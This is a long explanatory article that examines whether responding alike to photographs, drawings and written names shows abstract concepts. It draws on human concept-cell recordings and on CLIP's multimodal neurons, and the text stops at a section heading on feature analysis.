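# Responding alike to photographs, drawings and written words as a test for abstract concepts

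## What is the test, and what do "abstract" and "concept" mean in it?

Brains and artificial neural networks both contain units that become active when a particular thing comes into view. A few of these units respond in nearly the same way however the thing appears. For example, the same unit responds to a photograph of a person, a pencil drawing of her and her printed name. Neuroscientists, and more recently researchers who study artificial networks, have treated this as evidence that the unit represents an abstract concept, meaning the person herself rather than any particular picture of her. Their reasoning amounts to a test in which a unit represents an abstract concept if it responds to the thing in every form and does not respond to other things.

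The best-known use of the test comes from neuroscience. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, recorded from eight epilepsy patients who had electrodes implanted for clinical reasons. They found a cell that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to the letters of her name. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, described similar artificial neurons in CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. One responds to spiders, to the written word "spider" and to the comic-book hero Spider-Man.

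### The terms of the test

A *unit* is one element whose activity researchers record. In a brain it is usually a single cell, but an electrode sometimes picks up several neighbouring cells at once, and Quian Quiroga and colleagues counted these clusters as units too. In an artificial network, a unit is either an artificial neuron, which is a number the network computes from its input, or a feature, which is a pattern of activity that researchers match to a concept. A unit is like a smoke alarm in that people can find out what sets it off without looking inside.

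A *rendering* is a way of presenting a thing. A cat, for example, can be presented as a photograph, a drawing, the printed word "cat" or the same word spoken aloud. A vision model receives the printed word as an image, so when Goh and colleagues write that a neuron responds to text, they mean that it responds to a picture of the word.

*Invariance* is responding alike to the same thing across different renderings, and *selectivity* is not responding to other things. A good smoke alarm is invariant because it sounds for both burning paper and burning fat, and selective because it stays silent for steam from a shower. The test needs both properties because either is easy to achieve alone, since an alarm that is stuck on will sound for every fire and one with a flat battery will stay silent for steam.

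Quian Quiroga and colleagues combined the two properties in one measure. For a given unit and person, they set a threshold of activity and counted the share of that person's pictures that drove the unit above it (the hits) and the share of all other pictures that did the same (the false positives). Lowering the threshold step by step raises both shares, and plotting one against the other gives a curve. The area under the curve is 1 if every picture of the person excites the unit more than any other picture does, and about 0.5 if the unit does not distinguish them at all. To guard against chance results, the researchers drew the same curve for 99 randomly chosen sets of pictures and called a unit invariant only if its area was larger than all 99. Their "invariance" therefore includes selectivity. It is also looser than the one-sentence test, since a unit need only respond "mainly, albeit not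 necessarily uniquely" to one person or thing. A unit could also reach a high score on photographs alone, so the responses to written names had to be examined separately.

No experiment can show "every rendering" of a concept or all the "other things" to compare it with. The sessions with the patients lasted about half an hour each, and Quian Quiroga and colleagues conceded that they could explore only a tiny part of the range of possible pictures. The choice of other things matters as much as their number. Gosline (2005), in *Why your brain has a Jennifer Aniston cell*, reported that one patient's neuron fired both for Aniston and for Lisa Kudrow, who acted beside her in the television series *Friends*. Such a cell looks highly selective when the other pictures show buildings and strangers, but it might not if they showed the rest of the cast. Passing the test is therefore always relative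 to the items shown.

A *cue* is a piece of evidence about what a thing is, such as its shape or a label on it. An *isolated trial* is a test item that shows one rendering alone, such as a flash card with only a photograph of an apple or only the word "apple". A *conflict trial* is a test item in which two cues point to different things, such as a tin with biscuits pictured on the lid and sewing thread inside. The *authoritative cue* is the one that should settle what the thing is, in that setting and for that kind of thing. In the tin example, it is the contents. At a pharmacy, it is often the printed label on the bottle, because two different white tablets can look exactly alike.

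The test, as stated, only requires showing each photograph, drawing or written word on its own. A unit can therefore pass without anyone having checked how it responds when a picture and a word shown together disagree.

### Three senses of "abstract"

Specialists do not agree on what "abstract" means. *What we mean when we say semantic* (Reilly, Shain and colleagues, 2024), a glossary by 52 scholars who study meaning, reports that many of them had struggled to understand what others meant by calling a word abstract. *On abstraction* lists six senses of "abstraction" that the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou distinguished. Three senses of "abstract" are enough to follow the test.

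In everyday speech, and in much of the research on words, an abstract concept is a concept of something that nobody can perceive. Justice and democracy are the usual examples, which *Is justice grounded?* contrasts with hat and cat. Psychologists measure abstractness by asking people to rate words on a scale from 1 (very abstract) to 5 or 7 (very concrete). Bolognesi (2025) notes in *Beyond concreteness* that raters agree about "table", "banana", "freedom" and "justice", but diverge sharply over words in the middle of the scale, such as "game". The line between what can and can't be perceived is also blurry because researchers have linked even beauty and fitness to sensory and motor areas of the brain, according to the 2023 *Consensus Paper* on abstract concepts. Philosophers apply a similar distinction to things rather than to concepts or words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's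 *Abstract Objects* (2001) opens with the view that every entity is either concrete or abstract, a division especially important in the philosophy of mathematics.

"Abstract" can also mean independent of format. A response is abstract in this sense if it is the same for a photograph of a thing, a sketch of it and its written name.

"Abstract" can also mean general over irrelevant variation. We can recognise a friend from the front or the side, in sunlight or under a street lamp, and a response that ignores such differences is abstract in this sense. This ability was known before 2005. Quian Quiroga and colleagues cite earlier work on monkeys, in which neurons showed some invariance to the size, position and viewing angle of an object.

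Format-independence and generality are both kinds of invariance, but they probably have different origins. The neuroscientist Charles Connor explained the difference in a commentary on the patient recordings. Two views of one face share a geometry, though theories differ on whether the visual system computes a common form from them or learns to link views that tend to follow one another in time. The printed name shares no geometry with the face, so a cell that responds to both must rely on a learned association. Connor concluded that such cells encode concepts held in memory, not visual appearance. Drawings fall somewhere between, because a sketch keeps only some of its subject's outline. OpenAI made a similar division when it presented the CLIP neurons in March 2021, separating simple distortions and changes of lighting or pose from sketches, cartoons and statues. In practice, a neuron can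 have one property without the other. Goh and colleagues compared their CLIP neurons with a face detector in an older vision network, Inception v1, which responded to photographed faces of many people but did not respond significantly to drawn faces or to text.

In this test, "abstract" means general and independent of format, not impossible to perceive. A concept of a spider can therefore be abstract in both senses, even though spiders are concrete. The concept of justice fits the test badly because a unit can't be shown a photograph of justice, only of things associated with it, such as a courtroom or a statue holding scales.

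Computer scientists tend to use "abstraction" for distance from specific instances, according to *Specificity ratings for Italian data*, so "animal" is more abstract than "dog", and "dog" more abstract than "beagle". This meaning is close to generality, but the test does not require it. Bolognesi calls this dimension specificity and argues that it is separate from concreteness, since "tree" and "black oak" name equally concrete things at different levels of detail. A unit can pass the test for something as specific as one individual, such as Halle Berry. The level of specificity still determines which variation is irrelevant, since a unit for dogs should ignore the difference between a beagle and a poodle, but a unit for beagles should not. Whoever applies the test therefore has to decide what the unit is supposed to be a unit for before a response can count for or against it.

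### What a pass on the test supports

"Concept" is at least as hard to define as "abstract". The philosopher Edouard Machery, whom Reilly and colleagues quote, warned that using the word "may damage our psychological theorizing". Here a concept is what a thinker uses to sort things, draw inferences about them and think of them in their absence. Theories differ on which of these is essential, and even on what sort of thing a concept is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) sets out three main options. Concepts may be mental representations, something like words in an inner language, which is the default view in cognitive science. They may be abilities, such as the ability to tell cats from other things and to draw certain inferences about cats. Or they may be abstract objects, the meanings that thinkers grasp. The choice affects what a recording from a cell or an artificial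 neuron could reveal. If concepts are mental representations, the cell or neuron might be part of one. If they are abilities, no single unit is a concept, and a unit can at most be part of the mechanism behind the ability.

Researchers use a pass on the test to support claims of quite different strength.

The most modest claim is that the unit carries information about the thing, meaning that someone who saw only the unit's activity could tell, better than by guessing, whether the thing was present. Wet pavement carries information about rain in the same way. Quian Quiroga and colleagues make a strong version of this claim when they write that an observer could, in principle, reliably decode the presence of an individual from a very small number of neurons. Recordings alone can establish that a unit carries information, and invariance and selectivity are the right things to measure.

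The claim that the unit *represents* the thing is stronger. It requires the rest of the system to use the unit's activity as a sign of the thing, which means the activity can be wrong. A fuel gauge stuck at "full" over an empty tank is wrong because the driver relies on it to show the fuel. Recording a unit's responses does not show whether the rest of the system relies on them. To find out, researchers have to change the unit's activity and observe the effect. Goh and colleagues did this with certain neurons that respond to emotions. They gave the model a blank image, artificially raised a neuron's activity, and checked that the model's score for the corresponding emotion word went up. This is evidence that the model uses the neuron's activity, and the patient recordings provide no such evidence. It leaves open exactly what the neuron represents. Goh and colleagues compare their neurons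 to topics, which include a subject together with its associations, and they avoid the name "concept neurons" because it might lead people to overinterpret the findings.

The most ambitious claim is that the system *possesses* the concept. It is about the whole brain or network, which must be able to do at least some of what concepts are for. Suppose that possessing the concept of a cat takes both the sorting and the inferences in the encyclopedia's example. A cat flap that reads microchips does the sorting. It tells the household's cat from the neighbour's and locks or unlocks accordingly, so something inside it may represent the household's cat in a thin sense. But the flap draws no further inferences about the cat, so we would not say it has the concept. A system may also have an ability that no single unit displays. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often recognise that a photograph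 came from San Francisco, but they could not find a San Francisco neuron.

In practice people slide from one claim to the next. In their paper, Quian Quiroga and colleagues call the data "compatible with" an abstract representation of a person's identity. In Scientific American's *One Face, One Neuron*, Quian Quiroga said that the neuron responds to "the abstract concept of Halle Berry rather than to any particular visual feature", and he took this to suggest that people store memories as abstract concepts. The slide does little harm with a patient, because she can show that she has a concept of Halle Berry by saying who the actress is and what films she has made. We have no such settled evidence for an artificial network, so a researcher who moves from "this unit responds alike" to "this model has the concept" relies much more on the unit's behaviour.

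### The apple labelled "iPod"

CLIP classified a plain Granny Smith apple correctly but classified it as an iPod once it carried a label reading "iPod", according to HotHardware's *OpenAI's Complex Visual AI System Tripped Up By Stray Text*. A unit that responds alike to an iPod and to the word "iPod" passes the test when each is shown alone, but its response to the word could help produce the wrong answer when the word appears on an apple.

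On one view, sameness of response is enough for the unit to represent the concept, and classifying the labeled apple as an iPod is a mistake in applying it, of a kind that people with good concepts also make. On the other view, having the concept of an iPod includes knowing which cue settles whether something is one. A system that goes by the paper label instead of the fruit has learned that a word and a set of pictures go together, but it still lacks part of the concept.

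## How do cells in the human brain respond to a photograph, a sketch and a name?

The cells that made the test famous are in the medial temporal lobe, a region on the inner side of each half of the brain that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala. People need this region to form lasting memories, but those who lose parts of it on both sides can generally still see pictures normally. Researchers can record single cells there only in people who already have electrodes implanted for medical reasons, such as the eight epilepsy patients in the 2005 study. Their electrodes stayed in for seven to ten days while doctors looked for where their seizures began.

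### From 993 units to eight

Quian Quiroga and colleagues began each round with a screening session, using a laptop to show the patient about 94 pictures of famous people, buildings, animals and objects, including some chosen after an interview with the patient. Each picture appeared six times for one second. The researchers then identified the pictures that had excited at least one unit, and in a later session they showed three to eight versions of each, varying the clothing, size and viewpoint. The patients only had to press a key to indicate whether the picture contained a human face, so they did not have to name anyone.

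Over 21 sessions, the researchers recorded 993 units, of which 343 were single cells and the rest were clusters of cells. They counted a unit as responsive if at least one picture raised its activity more than five standard deviations above its resting level and produced at least two spikes (the electrical pulses by which cells signal). The 132 units that met these criteria each responded, on average, to only 2.8% of the pictures, or two or three in a session of about 89.

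Of the 132 responsive units, 51 passed the invariance measure. Of these, 38 responded to a person, six to a landmark building, five to an animal and two to a food. In 18 of the 21 sessions, the researchers also showed printed names. Eight units responded to a person or thing and to the matching name, but not to other names. Six of the eight were in the hippocampus.

The units that responded to both picture and name, for which the experiment is best known, were therefore 6% of the responsive units and fewer than 1% of all the units recorded. Such cells may be more common in the brain than in this sample, because a unit could be counted only if the researchers happened to show the thing it responds to.

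### What the scores mean

The figure of 51 is based on the area under a curve of hits against false positives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit fires 6, 5 and 2 times for three pictures of an actress, and 3, 1, 0, 0 and 0 times for five pictures of other things. A picture that makes the unit fire at least as many times as a chosen threshold is a hit if it shows the actress and a false positive if it doesn't. A threshold of 5 gives two hits and no false positives, a threshold of 3 gives two hits and one false positive, and a threshold of 2 gives three hits and one false positive. The area under the curve through these points is 0.93.

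A quicker way to get the same number is to pair each picture of the actress with each of the other pictures and count how often hers produced more firing. Hers produced more in 14 of the 15 pairs, and 14 divided by 15 is 0.93. The exception is the pair in which her picture has a 2 and the other has a 3.

The 99 random groupings check whether such a score could be luck. For each one, we pick three of the eight pictures at random, pretend that they belong together, and calculate the area again. Eight pictures are too few for this check, because they allow only 56 such groups, and two of those score 0.93 or more. There is a 97% chance that 99 random draws include at least one of those two, so this unit would almost certainly fail despite its high score. One of the real units, in a patient who saw 87 pictures, fired to all seven photographs of Jennifer Aniston on her own. There are nearly six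 billion ways to pick seven pictures from 87, so a unit that ranks those seven above everything else will beat 99 random groups practically every time.

The 51 units scored between 0.76 and 1.00, with a median of 0.94. A score of 0.76 means that in about a quarter of the comparisons, the unit fired more for the wrong picture. The units called "invariant" therefore include some that separate their person from everything else and some that do so only roughly.

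The score also depends on what the researchers count as a picture of the person. The Aniston unit did not respond to photographs of her with the actor Brad Pitt. Quian Quiroga and colleagues counted those photographs as pictures of other things, and the unit scored a perfect 1.00. If they had counted them as pictures of Aniston, the score would have been lower.

### Spoken names and smells

A written name is still something the patient sees, but *Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2009), a follow-up by Quian Quiroga and others, added names spoken by a computer. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes two cells from that study. One, in the hippocampus, responded to three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name, and more weakly to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. The other, in the neighbouring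 entorhinal cortex, responded to pictures of Saddam Hussein and to his written and spoken name, but to no other picture, text or sound.

The researchers also used themselves as test items. The science journalist Carl Zimmer reports in *The legend of grandmother cells continues* (2009) that some cells responded to one researcher and to that researcher's name, although the patients had met the team only a day or two before. This is good evidence that the brain learns the link between face and name, and can do so quickly.

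A cell can respond to both a face and a name without responding alike to them, and six showings of each picture, the number used in 2005, are too few to tell the difference. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, therefore presented each item 30 times to six patients, using three photographs, a written name and a spoken name for each person. They found 47 cases of a unit responding to someone. The unit was invariant across the photographs in 77% of these cases, responded to the written name in 38% and to the spoken name in 45%, and did all three in 28%.

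Rey and colleagues then compared the responses to pairs of stimuli that had both excited a unit. The amount of firing differed significantly in 20% of comparisons between two photographs of the same person, 35% between a photograph and a written name, and 37% between a photograph and a spoken name. The gap between photographs and names was wider for timing. The delay of the response differed in only 8% of comparisons between two photographs, against 44% for a photograph and a written name and 55% for a photograph and a spoken name. These cells therefore respond in almost the same way to different photographs of a person, but often respond differently to a photograph and a name. Rey and colleagues think this is probably because pictures and words reach the region from very different parts of the brain.

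Some cells respond to smells as well as to pictures and words. Kehl, Mackay and colleagues (2024), in *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain*, had 17 patients sniff 15 odours and, in most sessions, look at pictures of matching objects. A cell in the amygdala responded to the smell of banana, a picture of a banana and the written word "banana". A cell in the piriform cortex, the brain's main area for smell, did the same for liquorice.

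Both cells were less selective than this suggests. The banana cell also responded significantly to the smells of orange and anise. The liquorice cell responded about as clearly to anise, an ingredient of liquorice sweets, as to liquorice. It also responded to the smells of cinnamon and peppermint and to a picture of a fish. Calling it a "liquorice cell" is therefore a judgement about which of its responses matter.

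### The thing, or what the patient takes it for?

The 2005 experiment had no planned conflict trials, but two of its results come close.

The Halle Berry cell responded to several pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, a character she had recently played in a film, but not to images of Catwoman that were not her. The response therefore depended on the person, not the costume. The evidence is thin, because Quian Quiroga and colleagues mention the other Catwoman images only as "data not shown", so readers can't check how many there were or how similar they looked. The person and the costume also conflict less than an apple and an "iPod" label do, because a picture of Berry in costume really does show both Berry and Catwoman.

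The other result involves a patient who mistook the Baha'i Temple for the Sydney Opera House. A cluster of cells in the patient's hippocampus responded to photographs of both buildings and to the words "Sydney Opera", but not to "Eiffel Tower". Because of this mistake, Quian Quiroga and colleagues treated the buildings as one landmark when they calculated the score, which came to 0.97. If they had treated the buildings as separate, the photographs of the temple would have counted as false positives.

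The simplest reading is that the cells responded to what the patient believed the building to be. But the two buildings looked similar enough to confuse the patient, so the cells may instead have responded to a shape that both buildings share. The response to the printed name is evidence against this, since the words do not have that shape, but the recording came from several cells at once, so one cell could have responded to the shape and another to the words. Telling the patient about the mistake and recording again would have helped to decide between these explanations, but the paper reports no such session. Whether a response like this one is an error also depends on the theory of concepts.

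Kehl and colleagues studied the same question using many mistakes instead of one. In part of their experiment, patients sniffed an odour and chose its name from four options, and they were wrong about a quarter of the time. The researchers trained a computer program to work out the odour from the firing of 200 randomly chosen cells, once with the actual odour as the right answer and once with the odour the patient had chosen. They repeated this comparison 1,000 times with different cells. For cells in the hippocampus, the program did better with the patient's choice in 69% of the repetitions and with the actual odour in 27%. For cells in the piriform cortex, it did better with the actual odour in 76% and with the patient's choice in 22%.

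When patients misidentify a smell, activity in the hippocampus tends to match their answer, while activity in the smell area tends to match the actual smell. These results are for groups of cells, not for single cells that respond to one thing, but they make the simple reading of the Opera House case more plausible.

### Which units count as concept cells?

Researchers now call these cells *concept cells* or concept neurons. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) describe them in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* as cells that respond to different pictures of one person or object and even to its written and spoken name.

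They used a simpler rule to count concept cells. Of the 1,415 units they recorded in 17 patients, 339 responded to at least one picture. They removed 25 that responded to more than one, which left 314 *selective* units. Of these, 86 also responded to the written name that went with their picture, and only those counted as concept cells. The rule did not require responses to several pictures or to speech.

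The rule also limits what we can conclude from the count. "Exactly one picture" means one of at most twelve, because the researchers tested the units only with the items they had picked for a later memory task. They had also already removed every unit that responded to two pictures, so all 86 were bound to be selective within that set. In four early sessions they showed no written names, so the true number of concept cells among the 314 may be somewhat higher.

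Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021) used a different criterion for concept neurons in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*. Patients compared pictures after reading a question such as "Bigger?". In some trials, the question named one of the pictured things. To count as a concept neuron, a unit had to respond to just one of four pictures and respond more strongly to questions that named that thing than to questions that did not.

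| Study | What had to happen | How often it did |
|---|---|---|
| Quian Quiroga and colleagues | response to a person or thing and to its written name, but to no other name | 8 of 132 responsive units (6%) |
| Rey and colleagues | invariance across three photographs, plus responses to the written and the spoken name | 28% of 47 cases of a unit responding to someone |
| Bausch and colleagues | response to one of four pictures, and a stronger response to questions naming it | 61 of 128 selective units (48%) |
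| Niediek and colleagues | response to exactly one picture and to its written name | 86 of 314 selective units (27%) |

These percentages measure different quantities, and they rise when researchers compare with fewer pictures or discard unselective units before counting. Even among the units that responded selectively to a picture, most did not respond to the name in three of the four studies, and about half did in the fourth.

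The share of concept cells also differs by brain region. Niediek and colleagues found that 43% of selective units in the amygdala and 32% in the hippocampus were concept cells, but only 12% in the parahippocampal cortex. This fits the 2009 paper's finding that invariance across pictures, text and sound increases from the earlier to the later stages of the medial temporal lobe.

### Firing when the thing is out of view

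Niediek and colleagues also tested whether concept cells are active when people think of things that are not there.

The researchers built a short picture story for each patient out of six to twelve people and things that had excited some of that patient's cells. The patient learned the story in the evening and then retold it from memory, naming each item in order. After the patient named an item, its picture appeared on the screen as feedback, and the researchers counted spikes in the five seconds before it appeared. In the hippocampus and the amygdala, concept cells fired more while the patient was recalling the item that the cell responded to than during recall of the others. In hippocampal concept cells, firing averaged about 1.5 standard deviations above its level for the other items. The average was about 0.7 for selective units as a whole, most of which did not respond to the name.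 The parahippocampal cortex showed no such effect.

The five seconds include the moment when the patient says the name aloud, so hearing or preparing the word could account for some of the firing. But in the examples that Niediek and colleagues show, the firing began several seconds before the picture appeared, and they report that it rose before the patient spoke. Nothing on the screen easily explains this early firing, since the previous item's picture was still showing.

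Bausch and colleagues found that firing also depends on the patient's task. Their clearest example is a cell that responded to a picture of a tie. When the patient saw the tie and then a strawberry, and had to say which was bigger, the cell fired again while the strawberry was on the screen, about 400 milliseconds later than it normally responded to the tie. When the patient saw the same pictures in the same order but only had to count red crosses, the cell did not respond to the strawberry. Of the 61 concept neurons, 33 behaved this way. On average, the effect appeared when the question was about the things themselves, such as their size or price, but not when it was about which picture was brighter.

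The tie cell fired while the strawberry was on the screen, when the patient was thinking about the tie in order to compare the two. It would be odd to call this a response to strawberries, though these 33 neurons are not selective if selectivity requires silence whenever something else is on the screen. An isolated trial with an easy task hides the difference between what patients see and what they think about, because they are then usually thinking about what they are looking at.

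Niediek and colleagues suggest that concept cells work as pointers, connecting to a network elsewhere in the brain that stores what the person knows about ties or Halle Berry, rather than storing that knowledge themselves. They add that the cells typically respond 300 to 400 milliseconds after a picture appears, when the person has already consciously recognised it. If so, a concept cell fires too late to help decide which cue settles what a thing is. Its firing would show which answer the patient reached, as with the Opera House, but not how the patient reached it.

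### Objections and replies

Critics of the "one cell, one concept" idea often point to the Aniston cell, which also fired to her co-star Lisa Kudrow. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, a review, notes that it did so even when Aniston was not in the picture. Eight of the 51 invariant units in 2005 also responded to two different people or things, as did seven of the 35 responsive units in the study by Rey and colleagues, some of them to more than two. CLIP's spider neuron, which also responds to Spider-Man, looks similar.

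Neuroscientists call a cell that responds to one thing only a "grandmother cell", after an imagined cell that responds to a person's grandmother. The idea is older than Quian Quiroga's work, and he has never claimed that his cells are so specific. Zimmer reports that Quian Quiroga does not think they fit the description, and that he suspects a network of perhaps hundreds of cells responds to each person.

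This reply is sound, but it leaves the harder problem of telling from a cell's firing whether two items refer to the same person or are merely associated. A cell that responds to both Aniston's face and her name presumably does so because of a learned association, and people also associate Aniston with Kudrow.

Rey and colleagues compared cells' responses to two photographs of the same person with responses, from an earlier experiment, of cells that had responded to pictures of two different people or things. The amount of firing differed significantly in 20% of the same-person pairs and 14% of the other pairs, a gap that could be due to chance. The timing of firing distinguished the two kinds of pair better, differing in 9% of the same-person pairs and 19% of the others. The strength of a single cell's firing alone therefore gives little sign of whether the cell is responding to one person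 twice or to a person and an associate. Rey and colleagues suggest that more cells respond in common to two pictures of the same person than to pictures of two associated people. If so, a group of cells could distinguish Aniston from Kudrow even though one cell in the group does not, which would support the claim that the brain represents Aniston but weaken the claim that this cell does.

The experiments may also make cells look more selective than they are. In *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006) analysed the probabilities and concluded that the recordings fit a code in which each cell responds to a small fraction of things rather than to only one.

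A rough calculation shows how an experiment can make a cell seem more selective than it is. Rey and colleagues estimate that about 0.2% of cells respond to any one familiar person or thing. If all cells are equally selective, each responds to about 0.2% of the things a person knows, or about 20 for someone who knows 10,000 people and things. If this person sees pictures of 100 of those things, most cells will not respond to any of them, and about 90% of those that do will respond to exactly one. Each of these cells will seem to respond to a single thing, although it would also respond to about 19 others.

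Quian Quiroga and colleagues similarly argued in 2005 that finding a picture that excites a cell in such a short session suggests that the cell responds to more than one kind of thing. In the example above, a cell that responded to only one thing out of 10,000 would have a 1% chance of being found. The recording method also tends to miss cells that fire very rarely, as Kehl and colleagues note, which creates a bias in the other direction. Even so, the small number of pictures is the bigger problem for anyone who wants to attach one name to one cell.

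The most recent challenge is that some of the tuning may be visual. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe*, showed 14 patients 500 photographs of objects from 50 categories. In the visual areas that feed the medial temporal lobe, activity rose or fell gradually along dimensions such as natural to artificial. With these dimensions as axes, each photograph is a point in a space where similar things lie close together. Cells in the medial temporal lobe responded to photographs in a particular region of this space. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory in the human amygdala*, based on 3,173 cells in the amygdala and hippocampus, reports the same kind of pattern across four experiments and argues that it explains why cells there appear to prefer certain categories.

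On this account, a cell might respond to many photographs of one actress because they all fall in the same region, without encoding any concept of her. Quian Quiroga and colleagues tried to guard against this by choosing photographs that differed as much as possible, but a computer model can detect similarities between pictures that a person would miss. However, Cao and colleagues say that the things in one region are similar both perceptually and conceptually.

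The account explains responses to names much less well, because names do not look like the people they refer to. Both of these studies used images of objects, not people's names, so they do not explain how a cell could respond to both a face and a name. The objection is therefore strongest against cells that researchers called invariant on the basis of pictures alone, which were the large majority of the 51 cells in 2005.

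## Do artificial networks have units that respond alike to picture and word?

Researchers can record only the cells near a patient's electrodes, and each session is short. In an artificial network they can record every unit, show the network as many pictures as they like and change any unit's activity at will. This has made it much easier to find units that respond to both a picture and a word, and to see how weak the link between the two is in many of those units. The best-studied examples come from CLIP.

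### How CLIP works

CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder that takes in the pixels of a picture and a text encoder that takes in a typed sentence. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, and both lists have the same length. We can think of each list as an arrow in a space with many dimensions. CLIP compares a picture with a sentence by taking the cosine of the angle between their arrows. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

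The encoders learn together from 400 million pictures and the texts that accompanied them on the internet, according to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP. In each training step, the model scores how well each picture in a batch matches each caption. Training then adjusts both encoders so that each picture scores higher with its own caption and lower with the others. Researchers call this *contrastive* training because the model learns from the contrast between matching and mismatched pairs.

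To classify a picture, a user writes one description for each category, such as "a photo of an apple" and "a photo of an iPod". If I is the picture's arrow and T₁ to Tₙ are the arrows of the n descriptions, the probability of description k is

P(k) = exp(s · cos(I, Tₖ)) / [exp(s · cos(I, T₁)) + … + exp(s · cos(I, Tₙ))]

where exp means "e to the power of" and s is a scaling number that the model learns during training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that s is 100 and that a picture has a cosine of 0.28 with the apple description and 0.25 with the iPod description. The probability of "apple" is then about 95%, although the two cosines are nearly the same. The probabilities always add up to 100%, so if nobody has written a description that fits the picture, one that doesn't fit will win.

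Training uses the same formula, with the captions in the batch as the descriptions, and raises the probability of each picture's true caption. It also raises the probability of the right picture for each caption. Only the differences between cosines matter, because adding the same amount to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. CLIP therefore has to place a picture nearer to its own caption than to other captions, but the two arrows need not point in the same direction.

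CLIP's text encoder processes typed words, while its image encoder processes words that appear in pictures, such as those on signs or labels. Nobody trained CLIP specifically to read words in pictures. It learned to, presumably because captions often repeat those words. Goh and colleagues studied only the image encoder, and so only words in pictures. They found responses to these words more interesting than a match between the two encoders, which training already aims to produce.

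### Neuron 244 and its neighbours

Goh and colleagues concentrated on a layer near the end of the image encoder in a medium-sized version of CLIP. For each neuron, they generated images that excite it as much as possible and searched a large collection for the pictures that excite it most. They also made images of written English words and looked for the words with the strongest effect.

Neuron 244, the spider neuron, responds to real spiders, the written word "spider", people dressed as Spider-Man, comics and drawings of him, spider-shaped icons and some other words. The researchers compare it to the Halle Berry cell.

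To see how typical such neurons are, they examined a sample of 50 from the layer. They judged 76% to be interpretable, meaning that they could see one theme in what excited the neuron. Another 18% responded to several unrelated things, each of which made sense on its own, and 6% made no sense to them. Because the sample is small, the true share of interpretable neurons could be from 64% to 88%. Not all interpretable neurons respond alike to picture and word. Some respond to a style of drawing, to watermarks or to words ending in "-ing".

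Many neurons respond to both pictures and words for the same thing. One responds to the colour yellow and to the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". Neurons for parts of the world respond to the names of countries and cities, to local architecture and clothing, and to the matching part of an unlabelled world map. A country's outline looks nothing like its name, so visual resemblance can't explain these neurons, though it might explain a cell that responds to many photographs of one actress. For 64 neurons, or 2.5% of the layer, the five words with the strongest effect were all place names or other geographical words. The researchers estimate that about 4% of neurons are regional, or up to 8% on a looser definition.

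The researchers also built a classifier that sorts pictures into the categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, using on average only three neurons per category. The right category was among its five best guesses for 56.4% of the pictures, which is poor by modern standards but high for so few neurons. This shows that the neurons carry usable information, but not that CLIP itself uses them this way, because the researchers fitted the classifier separately.

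### One thing or one topic?

Neuron 244 responds to both spiders and Spider-Man, which share a word and an emblem. If we call it a unit for either one alone, its responses to the other count against its selectivity. It looks selective only if we say it stands for a topic, something like "spiders and whatever goes with them". OpenAI describes a similar case, a "finance" neuron that responds both to piggy banks and to a row of dollar signs.

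Goh and colleagues looked at this most closely in a neuron for Donald Trump, the one person who had his own neuron in every version of CLIP they examined. They collected about 650 pictures that excited the neuron to different degrees and sorted them by hand. Over 90% of the pictures that excited it most, to more than 30 standard deviations above zero, had to do with Trump. The neuron also responded to hats with his slogan and, more weakly, to people who worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. Pictures of black and gay rights activism pushed its activity below zero. They saw this in four pictures and confirmed it with twenty more that they picked from an image search without first checking the neuron's response.

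"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" describes the Trump neuron as a landscape of associations in which the person is "simply the tallest peak". Whether the neuron is selective then depends on the activation threshold we choose. Nearly everything above a high threshold is Trump, but a lower one also includes his associates, much as the Aniston cell responded to Lisa Kudrow.

One reason to use a low threshold is that weak responses are far more common than strong ones in these networks. Sorting over 400 pictures by hand showed that a neuron for East Africa responded most strongly to flags, country names and other national symbols. Its medium responses, which were much more frequent, had mostly to do with the ethnicity of the people in the picture. Someone who looked only at the pictures that excited the neuron most would say that it responds to a region, and would miss what it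 responds to most of the time.

Some neurons group things by spelling. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. Goh and colleagues call such neurons *conjoined*, because their subjects overlap superficially in one form, usually the written word, but the neuron responds to each subject in other forms too. A researcher who showed the first neuron only photographs of Philadelphia and the word "Philadelphia" could conclude that it represents only the city. Goh and colleagues haven't ruled out coincidence, since so many words resemble each other that some overlaps are bound to occur. They also suggest that conjoined neurons might be left over from early in training, when the model could not yet tell the words apart, or might be a way of fitting more subjects into fewer neurons.

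The layer as a whole also mixes meaning and spelling. The researchers took its response to a picture of a word and subtracted the average response to pictures of 10,000 words, to remove what all such pictures have in common, such as black letters on a white background. They then looked for the words with the most similar remainders. For "Xbox", these included "Nintendo" and "PlayStation", but also "Box" and "Lightbox". For "France", they included "Paris", but also "Francis" and the French words "les" and "des". In an older system that learned from text alone, the nearest words to "France" were other European countries.

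One neuron in CLIP responds to "Thank you", "Merci", "Danke" and "Gracias", but the researchers found no case in which the network linked a word in a non-Latin script to its meaning. Chinese or Arabic writing instead excites the neurons for the corresponding region, as a street scene from there might.

All this supports the decision to compare the neurons to topics and to avoid the term "concept neurons". It also suggests that single neurons may be the wrong place to look for concepts, since CLIP represents most of the people it can recognise with a combination of neurons rather than a neuron for each person.

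### Splitting activity into features

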